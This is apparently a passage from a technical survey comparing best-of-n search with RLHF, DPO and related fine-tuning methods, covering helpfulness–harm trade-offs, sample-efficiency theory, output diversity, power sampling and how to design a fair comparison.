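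Best-of-20 was compared with two fine-tuned models, Safe-RLHF and SafeDPO. Safe-RLHF applies reinforcement learning with separate reward and harm models, and SafeDPO adapts DPO to the same problem. All three methods started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions and used BeaverTails, a dataset with separate preference labels for helpfulness and harm. On 1,024 test prompts, Safe-RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, whether judged by a pair of larger reward and harm models or by GPT-4o-mini.

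The larger reward and harm models scored best-of-20 as more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, while GPT-4o-mini rated the two methods as comparable. Chittepu and colleagues trust the reward and harm models more here, because GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and harm models. GPT-4o-mini seems to have rated overall quality, which would hide a change in the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. However, the reward and harm models resemble the scorers that guided the search and may share their errors. Chittepu and colleagues also had to write their own version of SafeDPO, which had no public code. Safe-RLHF's lead is therefore better supported than best-of-n's lead over SafeDPO.

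Token-level guidance did worse than best-of-20 in these tests. ARGS, PARGS and a version of Controlled Decoding all produced less helpful answers than the reference model, according to the larger reward model, although their answers were less harmful.

Other token-level methods have done better against DPO. *LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared five guided-decoding methods with a DPO-trained model on 300 HH-RLHF prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. GPT-4o judged the answers. The win rates below count a tie as half a win.

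| Method | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| ARGS | 26.2% |
| Transfer-Q | 33.4% |
| CARDS | 41.6% |
| GenARM | 52.3% |
| LLMdoctor | 61.0% |

With 300 prompts, the standard error is nearly three points, so GenARM's lead could be chance, but LLMdoctor's almost certainly is not. Both methods train a second language model to score individual tokens. For LLMdoctor, Shen and colleagues first measure how much each token's probability differs between asking the reference model to be helpful and asking it to be unhelpful. These differences identify the tokens that matter most in the preference data, and a "doctor" model learns from them. To generate each token, the program raises the two models' next-token probabilities to powers and multiplies them.

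LLMdoctor does not change the large model's weights, but it still requires preference training. Its practical advantage is that a small trained model can guide a much larger one. Guided by a 7-billion-parameter doctor model, a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model had a length-adjusted win rate of 82.5% against a fixed 7-billion-parameter baseline. The 70-billion-parameter model trained with DPO had a win rate of 82.0%.

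### Rare answers

The reference model limits what search can achieve. If it gives a certain kind of good answer once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-16 will return one at most 0.16% of the time, even with a perfect reward model. A fine-tuned model could give that kind of answer almost every time.

Training can make rare behaviour common because its gains accumulate. When reinforcement learning finds a good answer, it makes similar answers more likely, so later samples contain more of them. If each round of training doubled their frequency, 13 rounds would raise it from one in 10,000 to 82%. What a model learns from one prompt can also improve its answers to others, while ordinary search starts again with each prompt. Hosseini and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, can even teach it answers that the reference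 model would never produce, if people or another model write the examples.

In the LARA experiments, where lower harm scores are better, best-of-20 averaged −3.50 when it ignored harm. Meeting a limit of −4.25 required a penalty weight λ of 1.7 on harm, but meeting −4.50 required 17.4, which leaves helpfulness with little influence on the choice. No weight could bring the average down to −5.00, because the reference model did not produce enough sufficiently harmless answers for search to choose from.

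Reinforcement learning also works poorly when good answers are very rare, because it has to sample them before it can reinforce them. Razin and colleagues study a simplified model in which every answer has its own parameter. Even with a reward model chosen to make training fast, their upper bound on training time is inversely proportional to the initial probability of a good answer. But a developer does this training once, whereas search must find a good answer for every new prompt.

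### Learning to write and learning to choose

The two approaches can also learn at different rates from the same number of examples. Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2026) study this in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, using strings of zeros and ones. A hidden rule determines the correct T-bit answer to each prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, the learner sees n example answers and picks the rule that makes the fewest errors, choosing from a fixed class of rules for predicting the next bit. In best-of-n, the learner sees n answers from the reference model, each marked right or wrong, and fits a reward model based on the same class of rules.

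Fine-tuning does well when the setting is realisable, which means that the class contains the hidden rule and every example follows it. Leaving out constants, Somerstep and colleagues prove that its error rate is then at most

V log T / n

where V measures the complexity of the class. For best-of-n, suppose that the marks depend only on the last bit, much as a marker might check only the final result of a calculation. The bound is then

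V T log n / (n log[1/(1 − α)])

where α is a lower limit on the reference model's chance of being right on any prompt. For 1,000-bit answers, length contributes a factor of about 7 to the fine-tuning bound and 1,000 to the best-of-n bound. The linear dependence on T is sometimes unavoidable: with fewer than VT/2 examples, best-of-n can perform poorly however many candidates it draws. A correct answer shows the learner every step, while a mark on the last bit reveals much less about the steps before it. If the marks depend on the whole answer, T in the best-of-n bound becomes log T and fine-tuning loses this advantage.

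Best-of-n can outperform fine-tuning when the class of rules that fine-tuning chooses from does not contain the hidden rule. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case in which fine-tuning gets the final bit of every answer wrong, even though another rule in the class would always get it right. Fine-tuning counts errors on all bits equally, so it may choose a rule that is right on most bits but wrong on the only one that matters. Fine-tuning also trains the model to continue correct text, but in use the model must continue its own text, including any mistakes.

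A search needs only a reward model that recognises right answers. If the best available one misjudges a share κ of the reference model's answers, and there is enough training data, the bound on the failure rate is approximately the smallest value over N of

(1 − α)ᴺ + Nκ

The first term is the chance that none of the N candidates is right, and the second allows for scoring errors. If the reference model is right half the time and κ is 0.01, six candidates bound the chance of a wrong answer at about 8%. If the model is right only 5% of the time, the bound is lowest at about 32 candidates, where it is 51%. Best-of-n therefore avoids one weakness of fine-tuning but still depends on coverage.

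Search can also do better than fine-tuning when the fine-tuning examples are flawed. In another construction, the class contains the hidden rule, but the examples do not follow it exactly. Fine-tuning does no better than a coin toss until the number of examples is at least half the product of T and the number of rules in the class. The number of examples best-of-n needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, apart from a smaller logarithmic factor and the effect of coverage.

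The theorems show that neither approach is always better, but they do not establish which case applies to a real language model. They also cover only supervised fine-tuning, whereas DPO and RLHF learn from comparisons or scores. Somerstep and colleagues expect fine-tuning to benefit as models become able to represent more rules, especially on tasks with long answers. They started from a 2021 GSM8K experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, in which best-of-n with a trained scorer overtook supervised fine-tuning as the number of training problems grew.

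### A reward model that suits search but not training

A comparison between search and RLHF can favour one method even when both use the same reward model. Razin and colleagues point out that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but RLHF with it can still be arbitrarily slow if the reward variance is low.

Razin and colleagues ran their experiments with Pythia-2.8B, treating the scores of a larger reward model as the true reward. They made a second reward model by shrinking the differences between those scores without changing their order. They trained other reward models on comparisons in the usual way, varying the proportion of answers written by Pythia itself. After putting all the reward models on a common scale, they measured how each one scored Pythia's answers.

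| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Within-prompt reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 100% | 0.26 |
| True ranking with smaller differences | 100% | 0.11 |
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 66% | 0.63 |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 59% | 0.31 |

Training on the reward model that ranked answers perfectly but scored them close together raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers, though these figures come from only a handful of reward models. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

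Best-of-n would pick the same answers with either of the two perfectly accurate reward models, but the training results differed greatly. An experimenter who used the reward model whose scores differed little and stopped training early could conclude that search was better, when the fine-tuned model needed more training or a different reward model. In further tests, the best reward model for RLHF also depended on the language model being trained.

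### Teaching a model to imitate best-of-n

A fine-tuned model and a searched model may differ because their target distributions differ, or because training fails to reach its target. Training a model to reproduce the best-of-n distribution helps separate these explanations. If the model reproduced it perfectly, a single sample from it would have the same distribution as the result of a best-of-n search.

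Several methods fine-tune a model to match the output distribution of best-of-n sampling. In BOND, Sessa and colleagues minimise the Jeffreys divergence, which combines the KL divergences in both directions. One direction penalises the trained model for giving answers that best-of-n rarely returns, and the other for neglecting answers that best-of-n often returns. The variational best-of-n method of Amini and colleagues uses only the first direction.

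Best-of-n solves the RLHF problem when the reward is the logarithm of an answer's quantile and β is 1/(n − 1). Amini and colleagues can therefore use the same reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, to train one model towards the best-of-n distribution and another towards the usual tilted distribution.

The comparison used Reddit summaries and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, with n = 100. A larger reward model that was not used in training scored the summaries. Best-of-100 had the highest win rate and average reward at all four sampling temperatures from 0.25 to 1. The imitation model came closest, clearly beating ordinary PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and performing similarly to it at 0.75 and 1. DPO was competitive only at the two lower temperatures.

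The gap between best-of-100 and the model trained to imitate it must come from training, because a model that matched best-of-100 exactly would leave no gap. The network may be unable to represent the distribution, PPO may stop before reaching it, or the quantile estimates may be too coarse. Amini and colleagues based these estimates on 200 reference answers per prompt. Half of the answers that best-of-100 returns are in the top 0.7% of reference answers, and a sample of 200 contains only about one or two answers that good.

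The difference between the imitation model and ordinary PPO is imperfect evidence about the target, because the two runs also needed separate settings for the KL penalty. A temperature below 1 also makes likely tokens more likely, so the model no longer samples from the distribution that training produced. At a temperature of 1, the two targets gave similar results and best-of-100 was still ahead, so most of the advantage of search at that temperature seems to come from the difficulty of training in this experiment. This fits the earlier calculations, in which best-of-n and the tilted distribution had similar average rewards at the same KL divergence.

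The method of imitation also matters. In a second experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, varying how far each method moved from the reference model. They identified the results that no other fine-tuned model beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Variational best-of-n supplied 50% of these, DPO 42%, and PPO and BoNBoN, another imitation method, 4% each. When they replaced win rate with average reward, variational best-of-n's share stayed at 50%, but PPO's rose to 33% and DPO's fell to 10%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n winners gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Best-of-n itself outperformed all the fine-tuned models.

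### Training a model that will be searched

A developer can also search the answers of a fine-tuned model, but the model whose single answers score highest on average is not always the best one to search. Suppose model A's answers always score 0.7, while model B's score 1.0 with probability 30% and 0.4 otherwise. A single answer from A scores higher on average, 0.70 against 0.58. If the developer instead picks the highest-scoring of four answers (best-of-4), B averages 0.86 and A stays at 0.70.

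In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal in programming. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on problems from CodeContests, using the share of tests passed as the reward. They then measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs is correct, on CodeContests and LiveCodeBench.

| Model | CodeContests, pass@1 | CodeContests, pass@128 | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@128 |
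|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 21.1% | 54.1% | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 25.7% | 51.6% | 26.8% | 49.3% |

The fine-tuned model was better with one attempt and slightly worse with 128. Either model with 128 attempts solved far more problems than the fine-tuned model with one, but achieving pass@128 in practice requires a way to identify a correct solution. Tests can often do this for code, but a reward model cannot do it reliably for essays. The results also depended on the training reward. When Bagirov and colleagues rewarded only solutions that passed every test, training lowered pass@1 on CodeContests to 9.2% and pass@128 to 22.7%.

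One way to prepare a model for search is to train it to maximise max@k, the expected highest reward among k answers. The method samples a batch of answers and credits each in proportion to the average highest reward across all groups of k that include it. Suppose four programs pass 0%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the tests, and k is 2. The average highest scores over the pairs that include each program are 57%, 57%, 67% and 100%. The first two programs receive equal credit because they share one pair, and a better program sets the highest score in each of their other pairs. Ordinary training would favour the second program over the first. Training for max@k therefore puts more emphasis on finding an excellent answer than on improving poor ones. It raised max@k by up to 3.7 percentage points over the baselines.

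In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) optimise a model's win rate against a reference model when both use the same search, for tasks with preference-based rewards. They prove that the best model solves an ordinary RLHF problem with a transformed reward. In practice, they convert each score to its quantile among the reference model's answers to that prompt, apply a function suited to the planned search, and use the result as the reward for reinforcement learning. Using the quantile unchanged targets the win rate of single answers, and using its logarithm gives the objective for imitating best-of-n.

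In tests on helpful dialogue and Reddit summaries, this training improved the win rate under best-of-n by 3–8% compared with other fine-tuning methods. A judge separate from the training reward model decided the comparisons. Balashankar and colleagues also trained models to withstand attackers who sample repeatedly and keep the most harmful answer. A wide spread of rewards is a weakness against such an attacker. If the scores in the earlier example measured safety, the worst of four answers would average 0.70 for model A and about 0.40 for model B.

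## How varied the outputs of searched and fine-tuned models are

Fine-tuning usually reduces the number of different texts a model is likely to write far more than best-of-n does. Most measurements come from fine-tuned models because few experiments have run a search repeatedly on the same prompt, so part of the evidence on search comes from a calculation.

### How much variety selection can remove

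The entropy of a distribution p over answers is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

and e^H is the number of equally likely answers that would be just as hard to predict. If the reference model has M equally likely answers to a prompt, its entropy is log M, and the KL divergence of any changed distribution q is log M − H(q). The entropy lost then equals the KL divergence, which is at most 1.84 nats for best-of-16. The effective number of answers falls to about a sixth of the original at worst.

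If fine-tuning halves the number of plausible next tokens at every step of a 200-token answer, it removes 200 × log 2, or 139 nats, and divides the effective number of answers by 2²⁰⁰. Best-of-n would need more than 10⁶⁰ candidates to remove as much. The 1.84 nats of best-of-16, spread over 200 tokens, reduce the effective number of choices per token by less than 1%.

The result for best-of-16 depends on the answers being equally likely. A reference model that gives one stock refusal 20% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among e¹⁰⁰ different answers has an entropy of about 80 nats. If the reward model ranks the refusal first, best-of-16 returns it 97% of the time and the entropy drops to about 3 nats. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most sixteen times as likely, so it can make one answer dominate the output only if the reference model already gives that answer fairly often. If the reward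 model scores rare answers higher, selection can raise the entropy.

Entropy also treats texts as different even when they share a trait such as tone. If one in ten of the reference model's answers is cheerful and the reward model ranks those answers highest, 81% of best-of-16 answers will be cheerful. A user would notice the sameness even though the number of possible texts remains enormous.

### The branching factor before and after alignment

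*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures how much fine-tuning narrows a model's choice of tokens. It uses the branching factor, e^(H/N), where H is the entropy of the model's answers and N is their length in tokens. A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4.

One study compared Llama-2 and Llama-3 models before and after alignment tuning, which here covers instruction tuning and RLHF. The tasks included reasoning questions, news articles and stories. The study drew 50 answers per prompt at a temperature of 1, sampling only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. Alignment tuning cut the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and by as much as tenfold at the start of an answer, from about 12 to 1.2.

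Cutting the effective number of choices at each token by a factor of two to five would remove 139 to 322 nats of entropy if the cut held for 200 tokens. A tenfold cut at the first token alone removes 2.3 nats, which is more than best-of-16 sampling can remove from a whole answer when all answers are equally likely.

The branching factor usually fell over the course of an answer, in both base and aligned models. Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an answer with different text and found that this decline comes largely from the model conditioning on its own words, and that unexpected text can reverse it. When they gave base models a short opening in the style of an aligned model, the branching factor dropped quickly. They hypothesize that alignment steers a model toward less varied continuations that the base model could already produce.

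A search that starts from an aligned model inherits this narrow range of outputs. For a choice between two tokens, a branching factor of 1.2 means probabilities of about 95% and 5%, so in nearly half of all pools of sixteen candidates, every candidate would start with the same token. The comparison also covers all the training between a pretrained model and a finished assistant. Best-of-n and RLHF often start from a model that has already had some fine-tuning, so a fair test would compare their effects from that point.

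### Best-of-16 and RLHF from the same starting model

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran such a test with LLaMA 7B, a model now several generations old. They produced the reference model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons and used it both for RLHF, with the PPO algorithm and a KL penalty of 0.05, and for best-of-16, with candidates sampled at a temperature of 0.7. For a second task, instruction following, they used SFT, reward and RLHF models from an earlier project, AlpacaFarm.

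GPT-4 judged each output against a reference answer. On summarization, best-of-16 did best, followed by RLHF and then SFT, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which the models had not seen in training. On instruction following, RLHF beat best-of-16 on all three test sets, and both beat SFT. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why the order changed, but they note that the tasks are very different and the training procedures were not identical.

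The diversity scores are based on 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, sampled at a temperature of 1. One score counts distinct word sequences, with a correction for length. Another uses sentence embeddings to measure how far apart the summaries are in meaning. A third counts how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other.

For the same post, RLHF outputs were much less diverse than SFT outputs on the first two scores and about as diverse on the third. Kirk and colleagues also measured diversity across a collection of outputs, one from each post. In this comparison, RLHF was only slightly less diverse than SFT, and best-of-16 was at least as diverse as SFT on the first two scores.

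The across-post score may show that RLHF destroyed variety, but it cannot show that best-of-16 preserved it. A program that returned one fixed summary per post would have no variety over repeated runs and could still score well across posts. Results from OPT, a second family of models, show how much these two kinds of variety can differ. These are the scores for the version with 6.7 billion parameters, where the search used 64 candidates.

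| Method | Same post, wording | Same post, meaning | Across posts, wording | Across posts, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| RLHF | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Best-of-64 | – | – | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary each time it was given the same post, but its summaries of different posts were exactly as diverse as the SFT model's. The 0.86 for best-of-64 is therefore almost no guide to how much repeated answers to one prompt vary.

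Kirk and colleagues give numbers for same-post diversity only for SFT and RLHF. An appendix chart plots win rate against diversity, with panels for same-post diversity and best-of-n in the legend, but it prints no values. The quality results for best-of-16 used candidates drawn at a temperature of 0.7, while the diversity tests are described as using a temperature of 1 for every method. The quality and diversity scores for best-of-16 may therefore come from different settings, and its quality was worse at a temperature of 1.

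The entropy calculation suggests that best-of-16 only slightly reduced the variety among summaries of the same post, because a Reddit post can be summarized in many ways and no single summary is likely to dominate. An experimenter could easily test this prediction by running the search 16 times on each post.

Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalties from 0.01 to 1.0 in RLHF and found that heavier penalties gave less varied summaries of the same post, and generally worse ones. In theory, the ideal solution to the RLHF problem should preserve more of the reference model's variety as the penalty increases, so at least part of the lost variety must come from how training approaches that solution.

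In early tests on instruction following, the researchers found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect this is because the diversity scores suit short texts and RLHF answers are longer.

### Which stage of training narrows the outputs

The experiments with LLaMA and OPT suggest that the reinforcement learning stage reduces variety, since both models being compared had already gone through SFT. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the company Conjecture, argues that RLHF is not especially responsible. It compares three models of the GPT-3 family: a base model, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples, and text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF.

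The main test was to ask each model for a random number up to 100 and compute the entropy of its next-token probabilities. On one prompt, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, but the RLHF model did not. Across several prompts, no model consistently had the highest entropy. The reason given in the post is that RLHF includes a KL penalty, which limits how far entropy can fall, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has none.

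The KL argument is weaker than it looks, because in the stock refusal example a KL divergence of only 1.5 nats was enough to remove 78 nats of entropy. The evidence is also thin, since the tests covered only a handful of prompts and a single token per answer. A commenter objected that text-davinci-003 was far harder than its predecessor to steer away from its usual kind of poem, and that next-token entropy can miss such sameness. A model's word choices can vary at every step even if all its stories end at a wedding party. The GPT-4 technical report, published after the tests, includes a case of RLHF lowering entropy, as the post acknowledges.

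In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of reinforcement learning more cleanly by training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems without a supervised stage first. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Over 16 responses to a competition problem, the base model produced 15.6 distinct openings on average and the trained model produced 3.2. The trained model nearly always began "Alright, I have this problem". The number of distinct final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0. Reinforcement learning can therefore narrow outputs on its own, and can affect the wording far more than the conclusions. The GPT-3 example suggests that supervised training on selected samples can also narrow outputs.

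Preference tuning without reinforcement learning also seems to affect how much outputs vary. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained further with DPO and five related methods. They ran each benchmark 16 to 128 times at a temperature of 1 and calculated the standard deviation of the overall score. After the further training, the standard deviation fell on several benchmarks, including GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval.

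The standard deviation of a benchmark score differs from within-prompt reward variance because the score is an average over hundreds of questions. Before the extra training, the GSM8K score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across runs. If the model's answers to the 1,319 questions were independent, the standard deviation could not exceed 1.4 points. Some factor must therefore have varied between whole runs, and a change in that factor would alter the standard deviation even if the spread of answers to each question stayed the same. A rise in accuracy above 50% would also lower the standard deviation.

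### Searching by the model's own likelihood

Several experiments compare searched and reinforcement-trained models on repeated answers to one prompt, but their search uses no reward model. Power sampling aims at the distribution

q(y) ∝ p(y)^α, with α above 1

which makes likely answers likelier still. It is a tilted distribution in which the reward is log p(y) and β is 1/(α − 1).

Power sampling sharpens the distribution over whole answers, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose a model has one possible answer that starts with opening A, with probability 0.4, and three that start with opening B, with probability 0.2 each. Power sampling with α = 2 gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A is more likely. Sampling at the matching temperature of 0.5 squares the total probability of each opening, which gives A a weight of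 0.16 and B a weight of 0.36, so B is more likely.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, approximated the power distribution by repeatedly revising one answer, as QAlign does with a reward model. They set α to 4 and compared the result with GRPO training on mathematics problems. The table shows single-answer accuracy (%) for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
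| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Karan and Du also measured pass@k on MATH500. GRPO scored higher at k = 1, but power sampling scored much higher from k = 2 onwards. As k grew, GRPO's score levelled off, while power sampling stayed above the base model until the two met at large k. Searching therefore raised accuracy without losing the rarer solutions.

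Each answer from power sampling used about 8.8 times as many tokens as an ordinary one, so 16 of them used as many as 141 draws from the base model. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) reduce the waiting time by using sequential Monte Carlo instead. They report pass@k curves that match those of the earlier sampler, while models trained with reinforcement learning stop gaining from more samples.

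Zhang and colleagues later repeated the comparison with newer models and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, and found weaker results for power sampling. On AIME competition problems, reinforcement learning was 5.8 to 13.6 points more accurate than power sampling across four combinations of model and year. On MATH500 it was 10 to 11 points more accurate. Power sampling also did not increase the number of problems solved within eight attempts. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems under power sampling and 408 under ordinary sampling. The baseline may explain part of the disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues sampled the base model at a temperature of 0.6, and in the table above a low temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement on MATH500.

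Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether these samplers reach their target. In one run of Power-SMC with 64 partial answers, the final population descended from only six distinct openings. A simpler method ran 16 answers in parallel, kept the four most probable every 64 tokens, and copied them to refill the pool. It scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling alone. Ordinary best-of-16, choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, scored 67.2%.

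Talwar and colleagues also found poor pass@k for Power-SMC, but they took all k answers from a single run, where most answers share an ancestor. Azizi and colleagues' procedure returns only one answer per run.

Fine-tuning does not always reduce coverage. In the same study, Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards its own power distribution. Strong sharpening lowered pass@k, but mild sharpening (α = 1.5) raised it at large k.

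A distribution can lose entropy and still produce right answers more often. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 2% and 98 different wrong answers have 1% each. Sharpening with α = 1.5 raises the right answer's probability to 2.8% and pass@16 from 28% to 37%. If the right answer were rarer than the typical wrong one, the same sharpening would make it harder to find.

All of this is indirect evidence about search with a reward model. Such search can favour answers to which the language model assigns low probability, which likelihood-based search never does. Pass@k also reflects variety only when it leads to a correct answer.

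### What fine-tuning leaves for search to gain

A fine-tuned model with less varied rewards has less to offer a later search. Reward quantiles show by how much. For each prompt, take the reward at quantile u after fine-tuning and subtract the reward at the same quantile before. The average of this difference over prompts is the lift, ΔQ(u). Wang and Ying prove that the fine-tuned model's advantage when both models use best-of-n is

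∫ ΔQ(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

The weight is the usual one for best-of-n, so in a large search only the lift near the top matters much.

Suppose the reference model's rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fine-tuning raises the mean to 1 and halves the standard deviation. The lift is positive for the lower 97.7% of the distribution and negative above that.

| Candidates | Reference model | Fine-tuned model | Advantage of fine-tuning |
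|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.51 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.88 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.62 | −0.62 |

At every n, search adds half as much reward to the fine-tuned model as to the base model, and the two reach the same reward at about 27 candidates. Fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce the gains from search. When rewards are normally distributed, the tilted distribution that training ideally reaches has a higher mean and the same variance, so fine-tuning raises every quantile equally and its advantage never shrinks. A shrinking advantage is therefore a sign that the rewards are not normal or that training did not reach the tilted distribution.

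Wang and Ying found that the advantage of image generators trained with reinforcement learning changed differently on three tasks as more images were sampled. On prompts that ask for several objects in a given arrangement, training with the FlowGRPO method raised the average score for one image from 0.180 to 0.235. The original model moved ahead between 16 and 32 images, and with the best of 128 it scored 0.685 to the trained model's 0.666. The trained models' lead shrank but stayed positive on rendering text in an image, and it persisted on matching human preferences. On each task, the measured lift near the top of the distribution matched the pattern. The same reward selected and scored the images, so errors in a proxy reward did not affect the results.

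The theorem also applies to language models. When answers are either right or wrong, pass@k is the average reward of best-of-k with a perfect grader. The lift at the 99th percentile is then the change in the share of problems that a model solves more than 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues sampled hundreds of answers to each of 120 AIME problems and obtained these percentages for Qwen3-4B.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
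|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning led by more than eight points at up to 64 attempts, which covers most practical searches, but had lost its lead by 256 attempts. Training had increased the number of problems the model solved often, but not the number it could solve occasionally.

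The hybrid in the last row gains accuracy while losing less variety than the trained model. It samples from the base model except at the roughly 4% of positions where the base and trained models disagree about the most probable next token. At those positions, it takes the trained model's choice. The hybrid recovered about 90% of the gain in single-answer accuracy and produced 9.7 distinct openings per 16 responses, compared with 3.2 for the trained model. At 256 attempts, it scored 6.1 points higher than the trained model (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0), but its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

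Randomly choosing one of the two models for each whole answer did not have the same effect. With the proportions set to match the hybrid's single-answer accuracy, this mixture solved 61.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, no more than the trained model alone. However, the hybrid runs both models at every token, so it needs considerably more computation for the same number of attempts.

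## What a fair comparison would measure

Experiments that compare search with fine-tuning often change several things at once, such as the reward model, the sampling temperature and the amount of training. A fairer experiment would compare five ways of producing an answer with the same reference model and reward model.

| Arm | Weights | Candidates per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Reference model | 1 |
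| Search | Reference model | n |
| Fine-tuning | Trained to raise the proxy reward | 1 |
| Fine-tuning plus search | Trained to raise the proxy reward | n |
| Imitation | Trained to match best-of-n | 1 |

All five arms would use the same temperature, length limit and test prompts, and no test prompt would appear in training. The fine-tuned arm would use reinforcement learning rather than DPO, because DPO trains directly on comparisons and would not inherit this reward model's errors.

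Search and plain sampling use the same weights, so the difference between them is the effect of selection. Search and fine-tuning have different targets, and only fine-tuning has to train a model to reach its target. The gap between search and a model trained to imitate it measures the effect of training, as in the summarisation test of Amini and colleagues. If the imitation and fine-tuned models are also trained with the same algorithm, prompts and compute, the gap between them comes mainly from their different targets. Suppose the average true reward is 1.2 for search, 1.0 for imitation and 0.9 for fine-tuning. Search then leads fine-tuning by 0.3, of which 0.2 comes from the difficulty of training and 0.1 from the target.

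The imitation model's spread also depends on its training loss. Sessa and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-n winners can make the distribution too wide, while minimising the KL divergence in the opposite direction can make it collapse. In their summarisation test with n = 8, combining the two losses brought the model close to best-of-n as measured by the divergence in both directions. An experimenter who used only one loss might mistake its effect for an effect of imitation in general.

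The fourth arm should search the same fine-tuned model that the third arm samples from, so the difference between them measures what search adds after training. Training a model specifically for search, which *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts with imitation, would need its own arm.

The combined system also needs its own test for reward hacking. Wahi warns that one stage of optimisation can make a flaw more common and that a later selection stage can then amplify it. If fine-tuning raised the frequency of a flawed but top-scoring answer from 0.5% to 5%, best-of-16 would return it 56% of the time instead of 7.7%.

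### What to hold equal

Both methods can optimize against the reward model more or less strongly, so the result depends on which settings the experimenter compares. KL divergence is a poor basis for comparison because the two methods use it so differently. The remaining options are to compare the methods at equal proxy gain, equal true reward or equal compute.

The search rows in the next table come from the earlier normal model, with a correlation of 0.7 between proxy and true reward. The fine-tuned row is invented.

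| Method | Proxy gain | True gain | Within-prompt variance of true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1.77 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Search has lower variance than fine-tuning when the two are matched on proxy gain, which means comparing the fine-tuned model with best-of-16. Fine-tuning has the lower variance when they are matched on true reward, which means comparing it with best-of-4. Matching on proxy gain is suited to studying reward hacking, because it shows how much true reward each method obtains from the same increase in proxy score. Matching on true reward is suited to studying consistency, because a difference in average quality could otherwise explain the difference in variance.

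Experimenters should compare the two methods' whole curves rather than a single matched pair of settings, because the curves can cross, as they did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. They should also choose the matched settings on one set of prompts and test them on another, so that chance results in the first set don't decide the comparison.

Equal compute depends on how many prompts the system will answer. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025), which studies agents that learn from a teacher model's demonstrations, calculates the break-even point by dividing the one-time cost by the saving per use. If training costs as much as generating a million answers, the fine-tuned model saves 15 answers per prompt compared with best-of-16, and the break-even point is

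1,000,000 / (16 − 1) ≈ 67,000 prompts

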